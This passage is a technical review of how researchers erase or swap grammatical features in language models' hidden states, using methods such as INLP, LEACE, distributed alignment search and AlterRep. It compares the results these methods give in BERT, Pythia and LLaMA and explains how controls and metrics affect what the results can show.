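Elazar and colleagues found more specific evidence that BERT relies on part of speech. With the target word masked, erasing the coarse part-of-speech labels cut accuracy on determiners (words such as "the") from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT also predicted the wrong kind of word more often. For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after. Losing information about what kind of word belongs in the gap would cause this mistake, and general damage wouldn't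 obviously do so.

### The 2025 re-test

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment on three of the six properties, using all three erasers, each with its own random control. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after erasure, with the random control in brackets. Accuracy before erasure was 94.12%.

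| Eraser | Dependency labels | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 (4.67) | 14.60 (4.86) | 72.95 (90.21) |
| Mean projection | 79.49 (93.98) | 65.39 (93.85) | 86.87 (94.05) |
| LEACE | 86.82 (93.71) | 70.96 (94.01) | 90.18 (93.95) |

INLP failed the random control on dependency labels and fine-grained part of speech, where removing random directions did more harm than erasing the property. For fine-grained part of speech, this contradicts the original result. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to chance in how INLP trains its probes. INLP removed 765 directions in their experiment, compared with 585 in the original. Removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy to 5%, compared with 56% in the original.

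Mean projection and LEACE passed the control on all three properties. They removed at most 45 directions, and removing that many at random caused a drop of less than half a point. So BERT's word prediction does depend on something that these methods erase along with dependency labels and part of speech. But the dependence is far smaller than it appeared with INLP. For dependency labels, the drop is 85 points with INLP and 7 with LEACE.

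Even the two better erasers produce drops in accuracy of different sizes. Erasing dependency labels with mean projection lowered accuracy by about 15 points, twice as much as with LEACE, although linear probes can recover essentially nothing about the labels after either method. The ranking of properties also depends on the eraser. Dependency labels look more important than fine-grained part of speech with INLP, but much less important with the other two methods. A drop in accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the eraser, so researchers can't use it alone to measure how much the model relies on a property.

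After mean projection or LEACE, giving the labels back restored accuracy to about 97% for every property. After INLP, it restored accuracy to 87% for dependency labels and 92% for fine-grained part of speech. This is consistent with INLP removing more than it should have, but the test involves training a new output layer, so some of the recovery may come from that training rather than the labels.

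With the target word masked, erasing dependency labels with LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.0% to 48.2%, while LEACE's random control left it at 56.5%. Masking matters because it makes BERT work out the word from its context, as it does in training. The figures come from single runs, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say that repeating some of them gave similar results. The gaps between INLP and the other methods are too large for run-to-run variation to matter much, but the smaller differences between mean projection and LEACE are less certain.

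### Where in the model part of speech matters

The choice of eraser also affects which layer looks important. *LEACE* describes erasing coarse part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, then running the remaining layers on the result. With LEACE, accuracy changed little until layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11. With INLP, the largest effect was at layer 6. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, while LEACE removed 17, so INLP's effect at layer 6 is hard to attribute to part of speech.

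Elazar and colleagues also found the largest effect at layer 11 when BERT could see the target word, although they used INLP. They measured how much more harm erasure did than random removal, which may explain why their result agrees with the LEACE result. When the word was masked, the effect peaked around layer 3 and at layer 12. BERT seems to use part of speech at different layers depending on whether it has to copy a word or infer one.

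### Erasing at every layer

A concept erased at one layer may become readable again at later layers. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the target word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Part of speech must have survived in a form that the erasure didn't remove, and later layers turned it back into a form that a linear probe could read. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a similar recovery outside language, where a quantity erased with LEACE was almost perfectly readable again after a single attention step.

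Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduced, erases the concept at every layer. Because an edit at one layer changes the hidden states at all later ones, the researcher works through the layers in order. They fit LEACE to the first layer, apply it, run the edited states through to the second layer, fit LEACE again, and continue to the last layer. Doing this with INLP would be impractical, because its many removals at every layer turn the model's output into gibberish.

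The LEACE researchers erased part of speech from LLaMA and Pythia, two families of models that predict the next token, and measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method without LEACE's correction for correlated features raised the loss to 3.24. The researchers conclude that using only the older method would have led them to overestimate the effect of part of speech.

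They take these results as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on part of speech. That seems fair for LLaMA but less certain for Pythia, because three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than a baseline that predicts tokens from their frequency alone. The baseline's loss is 2.66, while the scrubbed 12-billion-parameter Pythia's is 3.20. A model that had lost only part of speech should still be able to use token frequencies, so scrubbing probably damaged something else too. Random erasure did not reveal this problem, since it raised the 12-billion-parameter model's loss by only 0.01.

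In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) used concept scrubbing to study how a model handles unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts. They trained a small model from scratch to translate English into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, such phrases modified indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat".

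The model translated 99.9% of familiar sentences correctly but only 47% of the new kind. Kumon and Yanaka then searched for a subnetwork, a part of the model that does better on its own, and found one that got 91% right. Scrubbing all information about phrase boundaries reduced its accuracy almost to zero, but scrubbing only the boundaries involved in modifying indirect objects reduced it much less. They infer that the subnetwork translates some of the new sentences without the syntactic information that a fully compositional solution would need.

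That inference rests on a small effect, so it depends on how thoroughly the narrow erasure worked. Kumon and Yanaka tested this by training a linear probe on the encoder's last layer after scrubbing. In almost all cases, the probe labelled every word correctly in 0% of sentences. This check is lenient because the probe could label most words correctly and still get at least one wrong in every sentence. It also can't rule out information stored nonlinearly. Their check for unwanted damage is more convincing. Scrubbing phrase boundaries from the full model only lowered its accuracy on translating individual words, which needs no syntax, from 90.1% to 88.8%.

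Erasing the boundaries involved in modifying direct objects considerably raised the subnetwork's accuracy on a harder version of the task, in which the phrases modified subjects, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup". Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the subnetwork had relied too heavily on the pattern in its training data. So a model can use a concept in a way that hurts its performance, and a test that looks only for drops in performance would miss this.

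### Erasure tests from 2026

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) examines a common shortcut in which researchers train one probe, remove its direction and treat the concept as erased. Jiang trained small models on artificial tasks such as parity, which involves determining whether the bits seen so far contain an odd or even number of ones. After the probe's direction was removed, a fresh probe trained on the edited states recovered the original accuracy in every case. For one parity model, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after.

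Jiang then ran INLP and compared each result with removing a random subspace of the same size. On parity and a second task, removing a single probe direction had reduced the model's advantage over chance by at most 5%. INLP reduced that advantage by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing random subspaces reduced it by at most 4%. On parity, INLP reduced it by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, a language model with a different architecture, compared with about 2% and 1% for random subspaces. A researcher who had removed only one direction would have concluded that these models barely used the information the probes detected.

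Jiang's title, which says that removing a single direction is not a necessity test, is true only of the probe's own direction. Parity has two values, so according to the theorem behind LEACE, removing the one direction between their averages is enough to keep any linear probe from reading it. In the toy example, number stays readable after removing the direction of $u - v$ but not after removing $u$. INLP needed 72 directions on average to erase parity from a small Mamba model whose hidden states have only 128 numbers. The random controls make general damage an unlikely explanation for Jiang's results, but LEACE might well have given smaller drops, as it did in BERT.

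In these tasks, it is also easier to find that the model needs the erased property than it would be for grammatical number, because the property Jiang erased was the answer the model had to give. Number is only one of several things that determine a verb.

Two further studies from 2026 found that erasing had little effect, but Jiang's check shows why neither result is strong evidence. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports removing one probe direction for memorised text from Pythia-70M. The model still recited the text, and the log-probability per token fell by at most 0.116. The paper concludes that the direction the probe reads is separate from whatever produces the recitation. However, the probe's signal fell only from 0.643 to 0.161 at the edited layer and partly recovered two layers later, so the model may still have been using what was left.

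*ORION* (2026) describes a Transformer trained with supervision on the state of a program. The researchers committed in advance to testing whether the model needed the eight directions that their probe used. Removing those directions changed accuracy by 0.000, compared with 0.005 for eight random directions, and they report that their hypothesis failed. Removing the eight directions along which the hidden states varied most changed accuracy by 0.150, so the test could detect damage, which makes the null result more informative. A fresh probe is still needed to show that the program's state was gone.

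Most of these models are far smaller than the ones people now use. Some 2026 work erases concepts from larger models but doesn't test how the models then behave. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, describes a subspace as necessary because, after its removal, a classifier could no longer distinguish the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. This shows that the classifier needed the subspace, but not whether the model needs it to answer correctly.

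### What a drop supports

If behaviour gets worse after an erasure, the model probably relied on something that the eraser removed at that site. Attributing the drop to the concept takes more evidence, starting with a control that erases the same number of random directions. This control can be too easy to beat. In the ORION figures, eight high-variance directions that nobody had chosen for a concept did 30 times as much damage as eight random ones. Jiang therefore also compared single probe directions with random directions of similar variance, which did almost no harm.

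*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another control, in which researchers also remove a subspace fitted to shuffled labels. This tests whether the fitting procedure itself tends to pick out directions that matter.

Even a drop that survives these controls may come from erasing a correlated property, because an eraser removes whatever predicts the labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the same problem with probes. Models learned to tell an ally the value of a secret bit and a rival the opposite. On ally trials the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could be detecting either. When applied to rival trials, such a probe ranked the true values almost perfectly backwards. An eraser fitted to the same labels would be equally ambiguous, so a drop could not show which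 of the two properties the model had used.

If giving the correct labels back restores the model's behaviour, their loss can account for the damage. If it doesn't, the eraser also removed something else. Tests of unrelated abilities, such as Kumon and Yanaka's word translation, also help detect this extra removal, and they don't require training a new output layer.

Some researchers think that erasure makes sense only for concepts that can be absent. *LIBERTy* (2026) applies LEACE only to a task about diseases, where a patient can lack a symptom, and calls erasure ill-defined for gender or occupation, on the grounds that LEACE assumes a value of 0 means "absent". Mathematically, LEACE doesn't need that assumption, because it only makes the model's average representation the same for every value of the concept. For concepts with no natural absence, such as grammatical number, a drop in performance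 after erasure still shows that the model needed to distinguish the values.

### What no change supports

If behaviour stays the same after erasure, the researcher can conclude only that the model did not need the directions that were removed. To conclude more, the researcher has to train a fresh probe on the edited states. If the new probe can still read the concept, the erasure failed and the experiment doesn't show whether the model needed the concept. If it can't, the model did not need the concept at that site in any form that this kind of probe can read. Probes on later layers can then show whether the model recovered the concept from elsewhere.

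One of Jiang's runs shows that even a successful linear erasure can mislead. After INLP was applied to a Mamba model trained on parity, a newly trained linear probe identified parity with 51.4% accuracy (chance is 50%), yet the model's own accuracy did not change. The edit was at the last of four layers, so the model had to get its answer from the edited hidden state. Information about parity must therefore have remained there in a form the linear probe could not detect.

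The researcher also needs evidence that the behavioural test could have registered a drop, which the ORION comparison with high-variance directions provides. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), which applied LEACE to BERT, attributes a null result on one negation test to a lack of room to detect a drop from a starting accuracy of 96.3%. This is less convincing, because a score that high has plenty of room to fall, as BERT's 94% did in amnesic probing. More likely, BERT could pass the test without the information that LEACE removed, or the information survived in another form.

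## What has swapping in a different value shown?

Swapping the value of a grammatical feature has shifted language models' answers in the direction that grammar predicts. The most convincing results come from swaps that researchers fitted to some sentence types or one language and that also worked on others.

### Relative clauses in BERT

In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", "the officers love" is a relative clause describing the skater. The missing verb is outside the clause, so it should be "is", to agree with "skater". A verb inside the clause would agree with "officers". Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep, their mirror edit, to change BERT's hidden state at [MASK] so that it encoded the verb as inside or outside the clause.

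To find the concept subspace, they generated 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause and ran INLP on the hidden states of words inside and outside the clauses. The sentences came in matched sets, such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". "Book" is inside a relative clause only in the first, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the word. All the verbs were in the past tense, so the training data had no visibly singular or plural verb forms.

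Eight rounds of INLP gave eight directions $w_i$ at right angles to each other. If each has length one, AlterRep's two edits simplify to

$$h_{\text{inside}} = (I-P)h + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{8} \lvert w_i^\top h\rvert\, w_i$$

$$h_{\text{outside}} = (I-P)h - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{8} \lvert w_i^\top h\rvert\, w_i$$

A positive value of $w_i^\top h$ means that probe $i$ classifies the word as inside a relative clause. AlterRep's inside edit flips any negative values so that all eight are positive, and its outside edit flips any positive values so that all eight are negative. Both edits also multiply the values by the strength $\alpha$, which was 4 in the main experiments. For example, with only two directions and values of −1.5 and 0.5, the inside edit would give 6 and 2, and the outside edit would give −6 and −2.

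Ravfogel and colleagues edited one layer at a time. They measured the probability of error, which is the probability of the wrong verb divided by the total probability of "is" and "are". They made three predictions about a model that follows English grammar:

- If the two nouns differ in number, the inside edit should raise the probability of error and the outside edit should lower it.
- If the nouns have the same number, or the sentence has no relative clause, neither edit should make a difference.
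- If the model represents relative clauses in general, a subspace found with one type of clause should also work on the others.

In BERT-base, the inside edit raised the probability of error at layers 5 to 8, with the largest rise, 14 percentage points, at layer 7. The outside edit lowered it by at most 2 points, at layer 6, within the margin of error. The probability of error was only 8% to begin with, so it had little room to fall. On sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the outside edit lowered it by up to 16 points, and BERT switched to the right verb in up to 30% of them.

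The improvement on those sentences is weaker evidence than it seems. BERT had preferred the wrong verb, so the probability of error started above 50%, and damage that left BERT with no preference between the verbs would also have lowered it. The second prediction provides a better check for such damage. When the nouns matched in number, the same edits caused no significant change, whereas general damage to BERT's choice of verb should have caused errors there too. Ravfogel and colleagues also repeated the experiment with ten random subspaces of the same size and found only very small changes, which matched none of the predictions.

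The third prediction partly held. Subspaces found with other types of clause shifted the errors in the same direction, but by less. Ravfogel and colleagues infer that BERT has a partly shared representation of relative clauses, along with representations specific to each type.

Probes identified clause boundaries with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial word embeddings, but only edits at the middle layers had the predicted effects. This fits the earlier finding by Lasri and colleagues that erasing grammatical number at the gap harms agreement only after layer 9. BERT may use the clause boundary in the middle layers to identify which noun the verb agrees with, and then use only that noun's number.

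The pattern was similar in most other sizes of BERT:

| Model | Number of layers | Layers where the inside edit raised errors as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | None |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 3 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 2 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 4 and 5 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 5 to 8 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 12 to 17 |

The results for the smaller models are less clear, because random subspaces affected them more than they affected BERT-base. Strong edits also raised errors in sentences where clause boundaries should be irrelevant, slightly at $\alpha = 6$ and more at $\alpha = 8$. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that an edit as strong as $\alpha = 8$ may produce hidden states too unlike those BERT normally computes.

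### Distributed alignment search

AlterRep takes its directions from probes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which instead chooses directions by their effect on the model's output.

The researcher first writes down a simple causal model of the task, such as "the verb takes the subject's number". For each pair of base and source sentences, the causal model gives a counterfactual label, the answer the language model should give if the swap works. If the base has a plural subject and the source has a singular one, the label is the singular verb.

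DAS then learns a rotation $R$, which describes the hidden state using a new set of axes. The researcher rotates the hidden states of the base and the source, copies the first $k$ coordinates from the source into the base, and rotates the result back:

$$h_{\text{DAS}} = R^{-1}\big(S R\,h_{\text{source}} + (I-S) R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here $S$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts $R$ to make the counterfactual label more likely, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The result is an interchange intervention on the concept subspace $P = R^{-1}SR$. With one dimension, it reduces to

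$$h_{\text{DAS}} = h_{\text{base}} + (a^\top h_{\text{source}} - a^\top h_{\text{base}})\,a$$

where $a$ is a learned direction of length one.

In the original method, the researcher has to choose $k$. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version called Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions during training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form, which replaces the rotation with any learnable function that can be undone.

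### Scoring a swap

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the counterfactual label. If $D$ is the set of swaps, then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{e\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(e) = y_{\text{cf}}(e)\big]$$

where $\hat y(e)$ is the model's output after swap $e$ and $y_{\text{cf}}(e)$ is the label. The term in the sum is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

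A tiny network from *Finding Alignments* shows how this works. It takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons mix the inputs by rotating them 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

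Suppose the base is $(0,1)$ and the source is $(1,1)$. Swapping only the value of $x_1$ would turn the base into $(1,1)$, so the counterfactual label is "true". Copying the neuron $h_1$ gives hidden values of 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The copied neuron also contains some of $x_2$. If we undo the 20-degree rotation first, each input has its own coordinate. Copying the first coordinate and rotating back gives 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

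There are 16 ways to pair a base with a source. Copying the rotated coordinate gives the right output for all 16, an IIA of 100%, and copying the neuron gives the right output for 15, an IIA of 94%. Leaving the network alone would score 75%, because the swap should change the output for only 4 of the 16 pairs. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the output should change.

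Even an IIA of 100% may not establish what the subspace represents. *Finding Alignments* reports perfect scores on two tasks. In one, a small network judged whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word. In the language model, DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis showed that the subspace contained the identities of the two words. Copying both identities also copies the relation between the words, so the swap worked every time. In the equality task, the subspace could not be split into the identities of individual items.

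DAS searches for directions that change the model's output, so it is less surprising when a direction it finds changes the output on sentences like those in training. A stricter test is whether the direction also works on sentences of a different kind. AlterRep avoids this problem because its probes are trained without using the model's output, so checking whether their directions change the output is a fair test of them.

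### Transfer to new constructions

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, ran this test on sentences in which a word or phrase appears away from its usual position. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" but comes before it. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so it still needs an object such as "him". A successful swap from the first sentence into the second should make the model predict a full stop instead of "him".

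They studied seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses, and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked". They trained one-dimensional DAS on Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, at each layer and at each position from the filler onwards. In the main test, they left one construction out of training and then tested the learned direction on that construction.

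They measured success on a logarithmic scale. If $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the answers that fit the base and the source, the score for one swap is

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{swap}}(y_s)}{p_{\text{swap}}(y_b)}\right)$$

where $p$ gives the probabilities for the base before the swap and $p_{\text{swap}}$ gives them after it. In the toy model, a swap scores 6 and erasure scores 3, so a positive score does not by itself mean that the answer reversed.

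Boguraev and colleagues also varied whether the filler was a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). The table shows the average scores implied by their regression for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, using the best layer at each position.

| Position | Construction in training, same filler type | New construction, same filler type | Construction in training, other filler type | New construction, other filler type |
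|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler ("who") | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| Article ("the") | 3.97 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 1.83 |
| Noun ("man") | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| Verb ("liked") | 11.55 | 10.83 | 7.09 | 6.77 |

At the verb, moving to a new construction lowers the score by only 6%. Changing between people and things lowers it by 39%, even within constructions used in training. So the direction carries something general about fillers and gaps, but it also depends on whether the filler is a person or a thing, which has no role in the usual grammatical account. Transfer is weaker at the filler, where a new construction halves the score.

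Two controls strengthen the result. One was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no filler. The other contrasted verbs that need an object with verbs that don't. Its possible continuations were again a full stop and "him", so it tested whether the direction simply makes a full stop more likely. In one-clause sentences, transfer to new constructions was significantly higher than transfer to either control at every position.

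Transfer was poor between sentences of different lengths. Boguraev and colleagues tested whether directions trained on one-clause sentences worked in longer ones, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked as far as "nurse", failed around "said", and gradually recovered by "liked". A model that processes text from left to right has no information to distinguish the two kinds of sentence before "said", which would explain the early success.

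Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, question how general the learned directions are. They point out that earlier tests had reused some of the output words. They trained DAS directions on Pythia-1B and tested them on new vocabulary and sentence templates, where the directions no longer worked well. Plain activation patching, which requires no training, gave consistent results on old and new sentences. They conclude that DAS had overfitted to its training set.

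This weakens the case for any particular DAS direction more than the case for shared processing. Patching showed that three attention heads in the middle layers helped carry information to the verb in all the filler-gap constructions. Multiplying these heads' outputs by up to 1.5 improved or maintained Pythia-1B's accuracy on filler-gap sentences from an existing grammar benchmark. However, new sentences are an easier test for patching than for DAS, because patching copies a whole activation from a source with the same new words, while DAS uses a direction learned from the old words. Patching also can't show which part of a head's output carries the information.

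The same method can also show that processing is not shared across contexts. Kumon and Yanaka examined words such as "any", which need a suitable context, as in "No student liked any" but not "The student liked any". Using patching on eight such contexts, they found different components and no single mechanism common to all of them.

### Transfer to new languages

Transfer between languages is a harder test because the words change. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, trained one-dimensional DAS in one language and tested the learned direction in others. For grammatical number, one English pair was "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". In the Italian counterparts, "L'uomo" goes with "è" and "Gli uomini" with "sono". If a direction learned in English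 also changes "è" to "sono", it can't depend only on English word forms.

The study covered 15 languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. Besides number agreement, it tested pronoun gender and filler-gap questions. Not every language appeared in every test; Chinese, for example, has no grammatical number of this kind. In all four models, swaps worked significantly better across languages than on the controls. One control paired the same sentences with unrelated continuations, such as "dog" and "run". Another applied each direction to the other two grammatical phenomena.

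In response to Kumon and Yanaka's criticism, Boguraev and colleagues also tested the directions with new output words. Transfer mostly stayed above the controls for number agreement and filler-gap questions. They could not run this test for gender because they found no suitable alternative words across the languages.

Directions transferred better between languages with similar grammar, a relationship that was significant at all nine sentence positions tested. This counts against DAS having found only a match between translated words, because such a match would not obviously depend on how similar the grammars were. But languages with similar grammar also tend to share related words and tokens, and the study did not have enough data to separate these factors.

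### Comparing quantities

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, used swaps to choose between accounts of how models answer questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" A model could convert both lengths to metres and compare them. Alternatively, it could compare the numbers and the units separately, then combine the results. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the units, the left quantity is larger when

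$$\log_{10}\frac{r_1}{r_2} + \log_{10}\frac{s_1}{s_2} > 0$$

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the two terms are 1.96 and −2. Their sum is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

Sasaki and colleagues trained DAS to find one subspace for each term and filled the two subspaces from different sources. For example, if the number comparison comes from "900 mm or 3 m" and the unit comparison comes from "8 cm or 5 m", the terms are 2.48 and −2, which sum to 0.48. The model should now choose the left quantity, 110 cm, although the right quantity is larger in the base and in both sources. A subspace that contained only the final answer could not produce this result.

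The researchers balanced the test so that half the swaps should change the answer, which makes chance 50%. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at the last token of the second unit was between 88% and 96% across four layers and three training runs. They also tested other ways of dividing the information, including one subspace for each quantity on a common scale. These alternatives had the same total number of dimensions, and their IIA was above chance but consistently lower. The model's hidden states therefore seem to group number with number and unit with unit.

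The swaps don't show whether the model compares quantities with a rough heuristic, as the paper's title suggests, or with the exact rule. The exact rule is to add the two terms, so a model that applied it perfectly could also score 100%. The evidence for a heuristic comes from a separate analysis of the model's preferences. When the two quantities were nearly equal, knowing only which number and which unit was larger explained 76% of the variation in those preferences, while the exact difference explained 2%. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify a unique mechanism.

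### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

A swap can produce the right new answer and still change too much. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark built around the attributes of entities such as cities, tests whether a swap changes the target attribute while leaving the entity's other attributes the same.

Suppose a researcher copies the country attribute from Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. The model should now place Paris in Japan, but its answers about untargeted attributes should stay the same. Copying Tokyo's entire hidden state could pass the first test, but it would fail the second because every attribute would change. Leaving the hidden state unchanged would pass only the second. A method has to be scored on both tests, because otherwise one of these useless edits could get a perfect score.

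*RAVEL* compares five families of methods on Llama2-7B. A version of DAS trained on several objectives at once performed best. The benchmark also showed that some attributes are harder to separate than others, and that separate representations emerge over the layers.

The grammar studies check for unwanted changes in a more limited way. Ravfogel and colleagues tested sentences where clause boundaries shouldn't affect the verb, and both studies by Boguraev and colleagues tested unrelated grammatical phenomena. These controls can reveal that an edit affects the wrong behaviour, but they can't show that everything else in the hidden state stayed the same.

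### What a successful swap supports

If a swap changes the answer as predicted, the value at that site can determine the answer for the input pairs tested. If the swap also works in new constructions or languages, this claim covers more pairs, and it is less likely that the swap works only because of particular words or sentence patterns.

A successful swap does not show that the model normally depends on the swapped site alone. In the study of languages, swaps worked in early layers at early words, and in later layers at the end of the sentence. These sites are probably stages along the same route, and none is the only place where the model holds the information. Other sites might also be able to produce the answer, as in an OR circuit. The swap may even act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

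At most, AlterRep raised BERT-base's average probability of error from about 8% to about 22%, so BERT still usually favoured the right verb. The edited site influenced the choice, but BERT either had other information about the clause boundary or also used directions outside the eight that AlterRep changed.

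## Which intervention does what it claims when both use the same probe?

Canby and colleagues used one set of probes on BERT both to reverse the subject's grammatical number (a swap) and to remove it (an erasure). On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well each edit did what it was meant to do, the swap scored 0.83 and the erasure 0.46. There is good evidence that the swap worked, but the erasure's low score is harder to interpret because an erasure has to be much more precise than a swap to score well.

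### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues measure an edit's completeness (how fully it changes the target concept) and its selectivity (how little it changes other concepts). They give the edited hidden state to validation probes, which were not used to make the edit, and compare the probes' predictions with those a perfect edit would produce.

To compare two predictions, they use total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other:

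$$\delta(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lvert p_i-q_i\rvert$$

Let $\hat p$ be the validation probe's prediction for the target concept after the edit. A swap should match $p_{\text{new}}$, which puts all the probability on the new value, and an erasure should match $p_{\text{even}}$, which splits it evenly over the $k$ possible values. Completeness is then

$$C_{\text{swap}} = 1-\delta(\hat p,\,p_{\text{new}}), \qquad C_{\text{erasure}} = 1-\frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat p,\,p_{\text{even}})$$

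The factor $k/(k-1)$ puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, because no prediction can be further than $(k-1)/k$ from a uniform one. With two values, a swap's completeness is the probability of the new value, and an erasure's completeness is twice the smaller of the two probabilities.

For selectivity, let $q$ be the validation probe's prediction for some other concept before the edit, and $\hat q$ its prediction afterwards:

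$$S = 1-\frac{\delta(\hat q,\,q)}{m}, \qquad m=\max\big(1-\min_i q_i,\ \max_i q_i\big)$$

Here $m$ is the largest distance that any prediction could have from $q$. After averaging both scores over the test sentences, Canby and colleagues combine them into reliability, which is their harmonic mean:

$$R=\frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

In "The boys with the keys [MASK] the door", a swap could change the subject's number from plural to singular. If the validation probe then gives "singular" a probability of 0.9, the swap's completeness is 0.9. If the probe gives "plural" 0.7 and "singular" 0.3 after an erasure, the erasure's completeness is 0.6. For selectivity, the other concept could be the number of "keys". If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the distance is 0.2, $m$ is 0.9, and selectivity is 0.78.

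The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores. Leaving the hidden state unchanged is perfectly selective but useless, and an ordinary average would still score it at about 0.5, whereas its reliability is close to zero.

### The comparison in BERT

Canby and colleagues took sentences from a corpus of over a million Wikipedia sentences, keeping only those for which both forms of the verb are in BERT's vocabulary. They edited and probed only the hidden state at the gap. The target concept was the subject's grammatical number, and the other concept was the number of the noun just before the gap, when that noun was not the subject. They trained the editing probes on 40% of the sentences and the validation probes on another 40%, and tested on the remaining sentences, roughly 305,000.

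The two concepts are correlated in ordinary text. In the test sentences that have both nouns, the noun before the gap is plural about 14% of the time after a singular subject and nearly 30% of the time after a plural one. A probe for the subject's number may therefore rely partly on the other noun's number, and an edit based on that probe would change both. Canby and colleagues removed the correlation from the validation probes' training data so that it wouldn't bias their measurements. They left it in the editing probes' training data because researchers often can't remove such correlations in practice.

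The comparison covers six methods. INLP is an eraser, and AlterRep is a swap that uses the same linear probes. RLACE, another eraser, searches for a projection that makes even the best linear probe do badly. The other three are gradient-based swaps. For these, a researcher trains a nonlinear probe, then adjusts the hidden state so that the probe predicts the new value, without changing any entry by more than a set limit. FGSM does this in one step and PGD in 40 smaller ones, while AutoAttack combines several search methods.

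The table gives the scores at BERT's final layer, with each method set to the strength that made that method most reliable.

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
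| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The paper gives INLP's completeness as 0.3308 in its table and 0.3503 in its discussion. The figure in the table is probably right, because it produces the published reliability of 0.4644, while 0.3503 would give 0.483.

Canby and colleagues conclude that erasers are far less reliable than swaps. At the final layer, this holds for AlterRep, but the gradient-based swaps beat INLP by less than 0.1 in reliability. Their weakness is the opposite of INLP's, since they change the subject's number but also disturb the other noun's.

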